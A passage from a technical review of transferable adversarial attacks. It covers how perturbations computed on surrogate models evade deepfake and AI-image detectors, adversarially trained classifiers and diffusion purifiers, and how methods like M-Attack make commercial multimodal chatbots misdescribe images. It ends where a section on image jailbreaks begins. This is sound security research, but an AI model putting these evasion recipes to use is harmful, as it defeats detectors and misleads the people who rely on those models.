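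The 64.48% also depends on the size of the pool, because adding a surrogate can raise the bound but never lower it. If 30 surrogates each succeeded on an independent 5% of the fakes, together they would cover 79%. Some successes may not need an adversarial direction, since one of 60 random noise patterns might also get a barely detected fake past the target. Mamede and colleagues give no figure for random noise.

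The strict pool still represents an attacker with some knowledge of the target. All 60 detectors were trained on the same real photographs, and many surrogates in the pool had the same pretraining as the target, which was the match that helped most under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The bound could be considerably lower for an attacker without these advantages.

### One example for several detectors

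An attacker who cannot see the target's outputs can use an ensemble attack instead. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RAID* on seven detectors of AI-generated images. They altered both real and generated images and defined the attack success rate as the percentage by which the AUC falls, so their rates are hard to compare with the others in this section. If a detector's AUC falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it does no better than chance, but the attack success rate is only 44%.

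When attacks used a single surrogate, their success depended heavily on how closely the surrogate was related to the target. At a budget of 8/255, attacks between the three detectors that use CLIP succeeded 73% to 96% of the time. The same examples succeeded less than 5% of the time against two convolutional detectors, one of which was a retrained version of the detector that Carlini and Farid had attacked. Attacks between those two convolutional detectors had success rates of 91% and 99%. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, had also found that attacks do not easily transfer between CLIP-based and convolutional detectors.

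The ensemble attack removed much of this dependence. Eddoubi and colleagues left out one detector at a time and attacked the other six together. The attacks succeeded against the omitted detector at rates from 48% to 94%, while random noise succeeded only 10% to 16% of the time, even at budgets up to 32/255. The attacker did not need to know the target's family, but the six surrogates usually included a closely related detector.

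The results were more mixed against nine detectors from outside the group, which the team attacked with examples optimised on all seven surrogates. At 8/255, the examples scored about 9% to 10% against three of the nine, roughly what noise had achieved against the original seven, and between 15% and 21% against four others. They scored 44% against DDA and 63% against OmniAID.

Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images, each in original and altered form. Sightengine caught 66% of the originals and none of the altered images. HIVE caught 60% of the originals and 44% of the altered images, a difference of only eight images. The test is small, but it shows that an attack developed entirely on public detectors can work very well against a commercial one.

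Uploading the images to a website could weaken the attack, because many sites recompress pictures and the perturbations were not designed to survive that. At a perturbation size of 16/255, ordinary JPEG compression cut the ensemble attack's success rates against CLIP-based detectors from 87–98% to 45–67%. Its success rates against most of the convolutional detectors fell much less.

### Detectors that look for the same clue

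Attacks can transfer well between detectors of different designs if the detectors all depend on one weak signal. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. These detectors pass an image through part of a diffusion model and measure how closely the output matches the original. Generated images tend to match more closely than real photographs do.

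The team tested three methods of this kind, each trained on images from four generators. At 8/255, white-box attacks cut accuracy to nearly zero. When the surrogate used a different method from the target, the target's average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about what guessing would give on a set of half real and half fake images. In a quarter of the surrogate-target combinations behind these averages, both were trained on images from the same generator.

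A detector with an accuracy of 50% may have missed every fake, not just half of them. One of the three methods scored exactly 50.00% as a target in every combination, which suggests that it gave every altered image the same answer. If that answer was "real", every fake passed. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failures to the differences that these detectors measure, which are so small that a slight perturbation can mask them. In that case, the attacker may not need a good surrogate, because many kinds of faint noise might have the same effect.

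### Adversarially trained detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested whether adversarial training protects deepfake detectors from transferred attacks. The researchers trained five detectors of different designs on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces, and attacked them at a budget of 9/255. Before any adversarial training, PGD examples made on one detector fooled a different detector 89.8% of the time.

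That is far above the averages Mamede and colleagues reported, and the set-up explains at least part of the gap. All five detectors were trained on the same images with the same procedure. The success rate is also the share of all attacked images that the target got wrong, which seems to include images it would have misclassified without an attack.

Serrano and colleagues then retrained the detectors on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% adversarial images. The table gives the average transfer rate over three attacks: PGD, the single-step sign method and FPBA, which also alters the frequency patterns in an image. The right-hand column uses images from Celeb-DF, a collection that none of the detectors had trained on.

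| Adversarial examples in training | FaceForensics++ images | Celeb-DF images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| Single-step, made on the detector's own design | 37.1% | 66.0% |
| PGD, made on the detector's own design | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, made on several designs | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, made on several designs | 6.2% | 57.0% |

Adversarial training made the detectors much harder to fool on images from FaceForensics++, the dataset they were trained on, especially when the adversarial examples came from several detector designs. It barely affected performance on images that had not been attacked. The most varied training lowered the AUC on FaceForensics++ from 0.954 to 0.943 and raised it on Celeb-DF from 0.798 to 0.829. But adversarial training gave almost no protection from attacks on Celeb-DF images, and training on single-step examples made the detectors easier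 to fool there. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned to recognise the particular traces that attacks leave on FaceForensics++ images.

For the Celeb-DF column, the surrogates and the targets had all trained on FaceForensics++, and only the attacked images were new. The column therefore does not show what happens when the attacker lacks the target's training data. The attack may also not have caused all of the errors, since the detectors were much less accurate on Celeb-DF even without one.

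Serrano and colleagues computed every attack on the original detectors, before adversarial training. The low rates on familiar images, including the 6.2%, therefore apply only to an attacker who uses an ordinary surrogate. An attacker who expects the defence could adversarially train the surrogate too.

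## Re-tests of transfer methods and of resistant targets

Researchers have published more than a hundred methods for making attacks transfer better, usually testing each one under settings they chose themselves. When researchers re-tested methods under the same settings, the best ones still produced large gains, but many newer methods did worse than older ones. Even the best methods rarely fool adversarially trained classifiers when the perturbation budget is small. Purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the classifier, have been easier to get past.

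### Momentum and random transformations

The plain iterated attack fits its perturbation closely to the surrogate, which is why ten small steps transferred worse than one large one in the first tests described above. Momentum was an early remedy. The attack keeps a running total g of the gradients it has seen and steps in the direction of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(w, xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(w, xₜ, y)‖₁

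xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The total starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values (its ℓ1 norm) keeps a single large gradient from dominating the total.

Suppose μ is 1 and the scaled gradient for one pixel is 4, 3 and then −2 millionths on three successive steps. The running total is 4, 7 and then 5 millionths, so the attack brightens the pixel each time, whereas the plain attack would darken it on the third step. Such a brief reversal may come from a bump in the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't have, and momentum carries the attack past it. Variance tuning, a later refinement, also uses the gradients at random points near the current image.

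Random transformations work on the image instead. The diverse inputs method (DI) resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. Later methods shift the image, rescale its pixel values, mix in a little of another picture, or cut it into blocks and rotate them. Many of them average the gradient over N transformed copies:

ḡ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(w, Tᵢ(xₜ), y)

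Here Tᵢ is the i-th random transformation. The surrogate gives a slightly different gradient for each transformed copy. Averaging tends to cancel the parts that depend on exact pixel positions, and the parts that remain are more likely to relate to the pictured object, which the target also has to recognise. The attacker in effect gets an ensemble of slightly different surrogates from a single network, but has to compute N gradients per step instead of one.

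### Features, smoother surrogates and later ensembles

A feature-level loss attacks the activity of a middle layer instead of the final scores. Networks of different designs are thought to have more in common there. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA), for example, minimises

Σₖ Δₖ · fₖ(x′)

where fₖ(x′) is the strength of feature k in the altered image and Δₖ is its importance to the surrogate's decision. FIA estimates the importance by averaging gradients over copies of the image with random parts masked out, so that features which matter only by accident get little weight. The attack then weakens the features that support the correct class and strengthens those that count against it.

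Another approach is to look for a flat peak in the loss, or to make the surrogate's loss smoother so that its peaks are flatter. Suppose the target's loss has a peak at x*, a short distance from the attacker's example x′. If H is the curvature of the loss at that peak, the example falls short of the peak by about

½ · (x* − x′)ᵀ H (x* − x′) ≤ ½ · ‖H‖ · ‖x* − x′‖²

At a distance of 0.5, the shortfall is at most 1 with a curvature of 8 and at most 0.25 with a curvature of 2. An attacker can't measure the target's curvature, but may hope that a region that is flat for the surrogate is also flat for the target. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* takes a related approach, treating the unknown target as a version of the surrogate with slightly different parameters and features and looking for an example that would fool all such versions.

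Newer ensemble attacks build on the original idea of averaging several surrogates' predictions. The common weakness attack, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, searches for a point where every surrogate's loss is flat and that is close to a peak of each one, to reduce both factors in the formula. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* aims to preserve the differences between the surrogates' perturbations, and uses reinforcement learning to set the surrogates' weights. Other methods avoid training many networks by training one a little further and keeping several variants of it.

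### The methods under one protocol

Wang, Ge and colleagues sorted the published attacks into six categories and ran them on the same 1,000 images at a budget of 16/255. They covered the kinds already described and also generation-based attacks, which train a network to produce perturbations. Most attacks used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, and the ensemble attacks used four convolutional networks. The targets were eight ordinary networks and five defences.

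Their overall averages include the surrogates, which inflates the results for every method, especially the ensembles. The table therefore averages over only the four vision transformers among the targets. The last two columns give the rates against an adversarially trained network and against DiffPure, a purifier.

| Method | Category | Four transformers | Adversarially trained | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
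| Plain iterated attack | Gradient | 12.3% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| Momentum | Gradient | 22.8% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| MEF, seeks flat peaks | Gradient | 81.6% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| DI | Transformation | 40.5% | 41.4% | 19.9% |
| OPS, combines many transformations | Transformation | 94.8% | 60.9% | 88.9% |
| BFA | Feature-level loss | 73.5% | 44.6% | 26.0% |
| DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate | Surrogate changes | 82.0% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
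| LTP | Generation | 78.9% | 41.1% | 26.0% |
| Plain ensemble | Ensemble | 54.4% | 43.4% | 20.6% |
| MBA, samples variants of a surrogate | Ensemble | 71.0% | 48.6% | 24.8% |

On the transformers, momentum alone nearly doubled the plain attack's rate, and the best methods raised it to between six and eight times that of the plain attack. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate until its gradients follow the distribution of the real images in each class, so attacks computed on it should depend less on features specific to that network.

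The specific method matters more than its category. Among the feature-level losses, BFA reached 73.5% but FIA reached only 24.7%, hardly better than momentum alone. Wang, Ge and colleagues advise against ranking the categories, partly because an attacker can combine methods from several of them.

They also conclude that adaptive ensembles beat plain averaging, but as noted earlier, their figures hardly support this. The common weakness attack does clearly worse than the plain ensemble (39.7% against 54.4% on the four transformers), although its developers reported that it improved transfer.

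The targeted results have a similar problem. Wang, Ge and colleagues report that transformation attacks designed for targeted use generally beat those designed for untargeted use, and they name Everywhere Attack as the best. But L2T, an untargeted method that they ran with a targeted goal for comparison, produced the chosen label on the four transformers 73.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for Everywhere Attack. Even L2T succeeded only 2.9% of the time against DiffPure and 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained network.

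A second test shows that such rankings depend on the test setup. Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran several of the same attacks at the same budget with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but against other networks and only on images that every model had classified correctly. OPS again came first, but BFA, at 51.4%, moved ahead of MEF, at 49.4%. At a budget of 4/255, OPS averaged only 14.3%, and no other method averaged more than 8.6%.

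### Unfair comparisons

One reason so many methods appeared to improve on their predecessors is the choice of baseline. Variance tuning reached 46.7% on the four transformers. Two attacks published after it, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached only 21.4% and 25.3%, and AI-FGTM did worse than plain momentum. Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that researchers had compared several transformation attacks only with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker.

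Unequal computation is another reason. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) compared 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision, using comparable settings for similar attacks. Under these settings, DI, one of the earliest transformation methods, beat all the similar methods that followed it. DI usually computes the gradient on one transformed copy of the image per step, whereas many successors average over several, so they can look better simply because they use more computation.

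Wang, Ge and colleagues report similar results. DEM, which is essentially DI averaged over several copies with different resizing factors, scored 65.3% on the transformers, compared with 40.5% for DI. Seven of the 15 transformation methods listed after DEM scored lower than it did. OPS, L2T and a few other later methods did clearly better, but some of their lead may come from extra computation, because the comparison did not hold the number of gradient computations equal.

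Other differences are easier to overlook:

- **Image format.** Some studies test adversarial images as unrounded numbers. A real attacker has to save a file, which rounds every pixel to a whole brightness step.
- **Model version.** Newer downloads of the standard ResNets come from better training and are harder to fool, so results on the old parameters can look stronger.
- **Visibility.** *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* found that attacks with the same perturbation budget differed greatly in how visible their changes were, both on automatic measures and to people in a user study.

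An earlier benchmark, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, also found that the evaluation of some methods was neither reasonable nor thorough enough.

### The choice of surrogates and the value of queries

Some ensemble attacks also query the target. They compute an adversarial example on weighted surrogates, submit it, adjust the weights according to the target's answer and try again. Their developers report high success after a few queries. Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*, re-tested such attacks on two datasets with 11 target models. They suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, partly because the surrogates varied widely between methods. Some methods had used three or four, while BASES had used 20.

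Homogeneous tests used surrogates from the same family of designs as the target, while heterogeneous tests used surrogates from other families. A third kind of test used targets built to resist adversarial examples.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the algorithm. Brau and colleagues found that attacks transferred often from surrogates related to the target, but much less often from surrogates in other families. In all three kinds of test, existing methods did worse than simple baselines, and attacking the resistant targets remained unsolved.

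An attacker who weighted every surrogate equally, and queried the target only to check whether an example had worked, did better than one who used the answers to adjust the weights. Queries may therefore be useful mostly for learning when to stop, as they are for an attacker who approaches the multi-source upper bound by trying one version after another.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate can matter as much as the method. Running OPS at 16/255 from an ordinary ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, instead of a ResNet-50 raised its success rate from 65.0% to 92.8% against ViT-B and from 67.2% to 96.6% against Swin-B.

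### Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within a budget:

min over w of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(w, x + δ, y) ]

Each step of adversarial training runs a short attack on the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the attacked inputs correctly. This tends to make the loss smoother and its gradient smaller, so according to Demontis and colleagues' analysis, transferred attacks should do less damage too.

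Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested this with 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Nine of the attacks relied on transfer alone, two combined surrogates with queries, and two used only queries. All the surrogates had ordinary training, and the budget was 4/255. The targets included an ordinary ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 with basic adversarial training, and Swin-L, a large transformer that topped the public RobustBench leaderboard of resistant models. The table gives some of the results, with the white-box package AutoAttack for comparison:

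| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| BASES (transfer and queries) | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA (transfer and queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square (queries only) | more than 40% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

None of the nine transfer attacks fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than 3% of the time. The most successful black-box attack was Square, a random search that needs no surrogate. The white-box AutoAttack succeeded far more often than any of these, so the classifier still had many weaknesses that attacks on ordinary surrogates didn't exploit.

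Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rate against the trained ResNet-50 by at most about three percentage points. At a budget of 16/255, only Square, TREMBA and another query-only attack succeeded more than 20% of the time.

That seems to conflict with the previous comparison, in which even the plain iterated attack scored 39.7% against an adversarially trained network at 16/255. But the network would probably have misclassified most of the images in that 39.7% without an attack. DRA's 70.8% is too high to explain this way, and *RobustBlack* did not test DRA or OPS.

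Among the resistant models, size made little difference to how well they withstood transferred attacks, while more varied training images and longer pretraining helped. The defence that ranked second on the leaderboard against white-box attacks combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled networks with only basic adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that attacks made on ordinary surrogates succeed by fooling its ordinary network.

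### Resistant models as surrogates

An attacker who expects the target to be adversarially trained can download a resistant model and use it as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by repeating their attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet in place of an ordinary one of the same design. On average, success rose by about 6.5 percentage points against resistant targets but fell by 35 points against the ordinary ResNet-50. Serrano and colleagues did not try a resistant surrogate against their retrained deepfake detectors.

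The biggest gains were large only in relative terms. Against Swin-L, an attack called GHOST improved from 0.5% to 8.2%, and BASES from 1.3% to 12.6%. BASES also benefited from having Swin-B, a smaller model with the same design and developers as the target, among its new surrogates. An attacker facing an unfamiliar model might do worse. According to Djilani and colleagues, *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, had already found that transfer improves when the surrogate and target have had the same kind of training.

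*Defense That Attacks* reports much stronger effects. The study trained 36 network designs adversarially, then computed attacks on small models and tested them on larger ones. Its attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over darker and brighter versions of the image. The table shows the targets' remaining accuracy on 2,000 altered images, so lower figures mean better attacks:

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
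|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The trained targets classified only about 59% to 69% of the unaltered images correctly, so their remaining accuracy makes them look weaker than they are. If 65% is typical, attacks from resistant surrogates made about 80% of the correct answers wrong, and attacks from ordinary surrogates about 26%. Both rates are still far higher than those in *RobustBlack*.

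The budgets explain much of this difference. *Defense That Attacks* used 16/255, eight times the 2/255 that its target models were trained to withstand. *RobustBlack* used 4/255, which is the standard budget on the leaderboard its targets came from and roughly the limit they were trained for.

The two studies' results also conflict for ordinary targets. Resistant surrogates were slightly better than ordinary ones in *Defense That Attacks* and much worse in *RobustBlack*. The perturbation budget probably matters here too, since attacks made on the resistant surrogates that Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested often fooled ordinary networks at 16/255 but rarely at 4/255. Training strength may also matter, because a model trained at 2/255 probably still relies on some of the fragile features that ordinary models use.

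Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that adversarial training has a hidden drawback, because it leaves different models sensitive to the same parts of an image. They took four adversarially trained networks of different designs and attacked each one using the others as surrogates, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Plain PGD succeeded 5.8% of the time on average and OPS 5.9%. Between ordinary networks, OPS had succeeded about five times as often as PGD, so its transformations added almost nothing between the adversarially trained ones. This fits the idea that resistant models already have much in common.

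It is less clear that this makes attacks on one of them a danger to the others. Even white-box PGD fooled these four networks only 14% to 42% of the time. The most successful transfer, PGD from Swin-B to ViT-B, worked 13.6% of the time, about a third of the white-box rate. So if someone breaks one resistant model, the others are more exposed than the percentages alone suggest. But 5.8% is still a low rate, and an operator who wants to stop small perturbations would be much better off with adversarial training.

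### Purifiers

A purifier tries to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the classifier, which stays unchanged. The simplest purifiers blur or compress the image. DiffPure adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. White-box attacks on DiffPure are awkward because its output is random and computing a gradient through so many steps takes a lot of memory.

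*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* reports that DiffPure is still vulnerable to transferred attacks. In the comparison by Wang, Ge and colleagues, OPS got past DiffPure 88.9% of the time and DRA 75.3%, using surrogates with no purifier. Most other methods failed more than half the time. The perturbation budget was again 16/255, which may allow perturbations too large for DiffPure's added noise to hide.

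Wang, Zheng and colleagues showed that an attack can also work at 4/255 if the surrogate includes its own purifier. The surrogate is f(gₛ(x)) and the target is f(gₜ(x)), where f is the classifier, gₛ is a purifier the attacker has, and gₜ is one the attacker does not have. For gₛ they used a fast diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, which made the gradient practical to compute. They averaged the loss over five random passes and ran 40 steps of PGD, which took 2.3 minutes per image.

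They tested eight purifiers on 500 photographs. The table compares ordinary PGD, which ignores the purifier, with attacks computed through the diffusion surrogate and through a simple blur:

| Target purifier | Ordinary PGD | Through the diffusion surrogate | Through a blur (mean filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
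| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Across all eight purifiers, the attack through the diffusion surrogate succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 16% for ordinary PGD. The choice of surrogate was decisive against the diffusion purifiers DiffPure, ContrastDiff and SSNI. Perturbations that survive diffusion also tend to survive blurring and compression, but those that survive only a blur contain detail that a diffusion model removes.

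These rates were measured with a surrogate and a target that shared the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker knew its parameters exactly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of the purifier. The test shows that hiding only the purifier gives little protection, but it doesn't measure how often a small perturbation would succeed if both parts were secret, as they usually would be to an outsider.

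### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training protects better than purification in these tests, but it makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. In *Defense That Attacks*, an adversarially trained ResNet-101 classified 61.5% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 classified 63.5% correctly. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested how adversarial examples age on ImageNet, ordinary versions of the same designs scored 76% and 77% on unaltered images. The gap of about 14 points is only a rough estimate, since the two studies did not use identical training or test sets, but it is large for adversarial training at only 2/255.

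Djilani and colleagues say that very large models and heavy data augmentation now make it possible to train against strong attacks without losing accuracy. Their figures partly support this. Swin-L classified 59.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, which overturned about 26% of its correct answers, so its accuracy before the attack must have been around 80%. That is higher than the accuracy of the normally trained ResNet-101, but Swin-L has 197 million parameters and ResNet-101 has about 45 million. A fairer comparison would be with a normally trained Swin-L that had the same pretraining, but they do not report one.

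Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 76% to 62% and raises its accuracy on attacked images from 10% to 60%. With a 14-point loss and a 50-point gain, the training improves overall accuracy only if more than 14/(14 + 50), or about 22%, of the images are attacks. Few public services face that many, but the loss may still be acceptable in a filter for malware or prohibited images, because one successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

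## Chatbots and models that read images

Multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can describe images in sentences, so an attacker can try to make them describe a picture wrongly. In March 2025, an attack that used three public models to alter photographs got GPT-4o to describe something like the attacker's chosen picture 95% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29% of the time. By October 2026, a newer attack succeeded more than half the time against each of 11 commercial models. But image attacks that try to make a model help with harmful requests have hardly transferred at all, even between open models built from the same parts.

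### Scoring a wrong description

Two correct descriptions of one photograph can use different words, so researchers can't score an attack by checking for a particular label. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions instead. The researchers paired each photograph with an unrelated target picture and altered the photograph so that a model would describe the target. The commercial model described the altered photograph and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. GPT-4o received only the text, so the altered image could not affect its rating directly.

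They counted a score above 0.3 as a success, which is lenient. By the judge's own instructions, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean that two descriptions share a general theme, and only higher scores mean that they share a subject. The table shows how the success rates on 1,000 images fell as the threshold rose:

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
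| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The team also labelled 100 target pictures with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered photographs matched at least one keyword 82% of the time but all of them only 13% of the time. The attack usually conveyed the main subject but not the details. Few of the matches were probably coincidences, because an older attack in the same test matched at least one keyword less than 10% of the time.

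### How M-Attack works

Li and colleagues' method, M-Attack, uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates. CLIP is a public model that matches pictures with captions, and it gives pictures with similar content similar embeddings. Older attacks moved the embedding of the whole photograph towards that of the whole target picture. When these attacks failed, about a fifth of the commercial models' answers used words like "blurry" or "abstract", so the models had detected the noise but not the target.

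M-Attack matches parts of the pictures instead. At each of 300 steps it picks a random crop of the photograph and one of the target, enlarges both to full size, and changes the pixels to increase

(1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(C(x′)), fⱼ(C′(t)) )

Here fⱼ is the j-th of m surrogates, C and C′ are the random crops, x′ is the altered photograph and t is the target picture. The perturbation budget is 16/255.

Matching whole pictures produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer. Plain iterated attacks on classifiers overfit in the same way, and random crops help against chatbots much as random transformations help against classifiers. Attacking an ensemble of surrogates also helped a lot, since success fell by about 40% when the team used only one.

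In the main test, on 100 photographs, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the budget cut to 8/255, the rates were 82% for GPT-4o, 46% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255 they were 26%, 11% and 1%.

Models that reason at length before answering were no better at resisting the attack. It succeeded 94% of the time against o1 and 35% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode. Li and colleagues suggest that such models reason only in text, about visual features that the attack has already changed. A later test on o3 is consistent with this explanation. The model sometimes detected something odd in the picture and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still matched the attack's target.

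### Newer attacks and newer models

Some of the same researchers traced a weakness in M-Attack to its gradients. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients from two successive crops were almost perpendicular, even where the crops overlapped. Vision transformers such as CLIP's cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, so shifting the crop slightly changes what falls into each patch. Their new version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from K crops at every step. If each gradient varies around the common direction with variance σ², and the average correlation between these variations is ρ, the variance of the average is at most

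σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ten crops, 10% of the variance remains if there is no correlation, and 19% if the correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, no number of crops can bring the bound below 10%. The new version also aims at a few pictures similar to the target, so that the attack depends less on one embedding.

The paper first appeared in February 2026, but a later revision tests models released after that. It keeps the 0.3 threshold and the 16/255 budget, and uses GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. These are the rates on 1,000 pairs of pictures:

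| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 97% |

On a smaller set of 100 pairs, the original M-Attack succeeded 40% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. In March 2025, it had succeeded 95% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 29% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain why the order reversed. A low success rate against one version of a commercial model is therefore poor evidence about the next version.

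In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues used a stricter test in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. It required a similarity of at least 0.5, as judged by GPT-4o. Their attack, IAU-FOA, groups the patches of each picture into ten clusters and matches the photograph's clusters with the target's, giving less weight to clusters without a good match. It also varies the brightness and colour balance as it runs. The surrogates were three CLIP models and two other public models. The table gives the rates on 1,000 pairs at 16/255. The team tested the last five models in August 2026.

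| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 38.3% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 50.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 63.0% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 24.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 29.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 32.3% | 61.4% |
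| Claude Opus 5 | – | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 55.3% | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues chose some of IAU-FOA's settings by trying it on the first six models, so these results are not from an entirely blind attack. But the settings also worked on the five models not used to choose them, with an average success rate of 66.7%.

Other attacks from 2026 reach similar rates. In May, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reported rates of 69.2% against Claude 4.6 and 76.5% against Claude 4.7. The attacks also work through the chatbots' ordinary websites. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind* (2026) shows an altered photograph of a panda that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described as a dog.

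Small samples make some published figures unreliable. On 100 pairs, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% against the first six models in the table, compared with 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. M-Attack-V2 also did about ten points better on the small set, so those pairs were probably easier. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, M-Attack-V2 scored 76% against GPT-6 Luna in one run on 100 pairs and 58% in another at the same budget.

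*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that four older attacks scored 0% on six commercial models at the strictest threshold, which required a similarity of 0.9. Their average similarity was only about 0.02 to 0.06, so they would have done badly at any sensible threshold.

### Visibility and filtering

The perturbations are often hard to see. Zhao and colleagues showed people a mixture of clean and altered pictures and asked them to pick out the altered ones. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, participants identified 42% of M-Attack-V2's pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27.4%. Against the three GPT-6 models, the attack still succeeded 44% to 51% of the time at 8/255, but no more than 20% of the time at 4/255.

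Filtering the image first helps only if the filter is strong. After JPEG compression, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o, 68% against Claude 3.7 and 82% against Gemini 2.5. The purifier DiffPure cut these rates to 72%, 20% and 56% at a mild setting, and to between 6% and 8% at a strong one. The strong setting comes close to generating a new picture, so it may also remove details that an honest user needs. These attacks were not designed to survive a purifier, so computing them through a surrogate purifier might raise the rates.

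### Images that fail to transfer

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it should refuse. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that adversarial text optimised on open language models also affected closed ones, though unevenly. Later work failed to reproduce such wide transfer. Image jailbreaks seemed a natural next step because adversarial images already transferred between classifiers.

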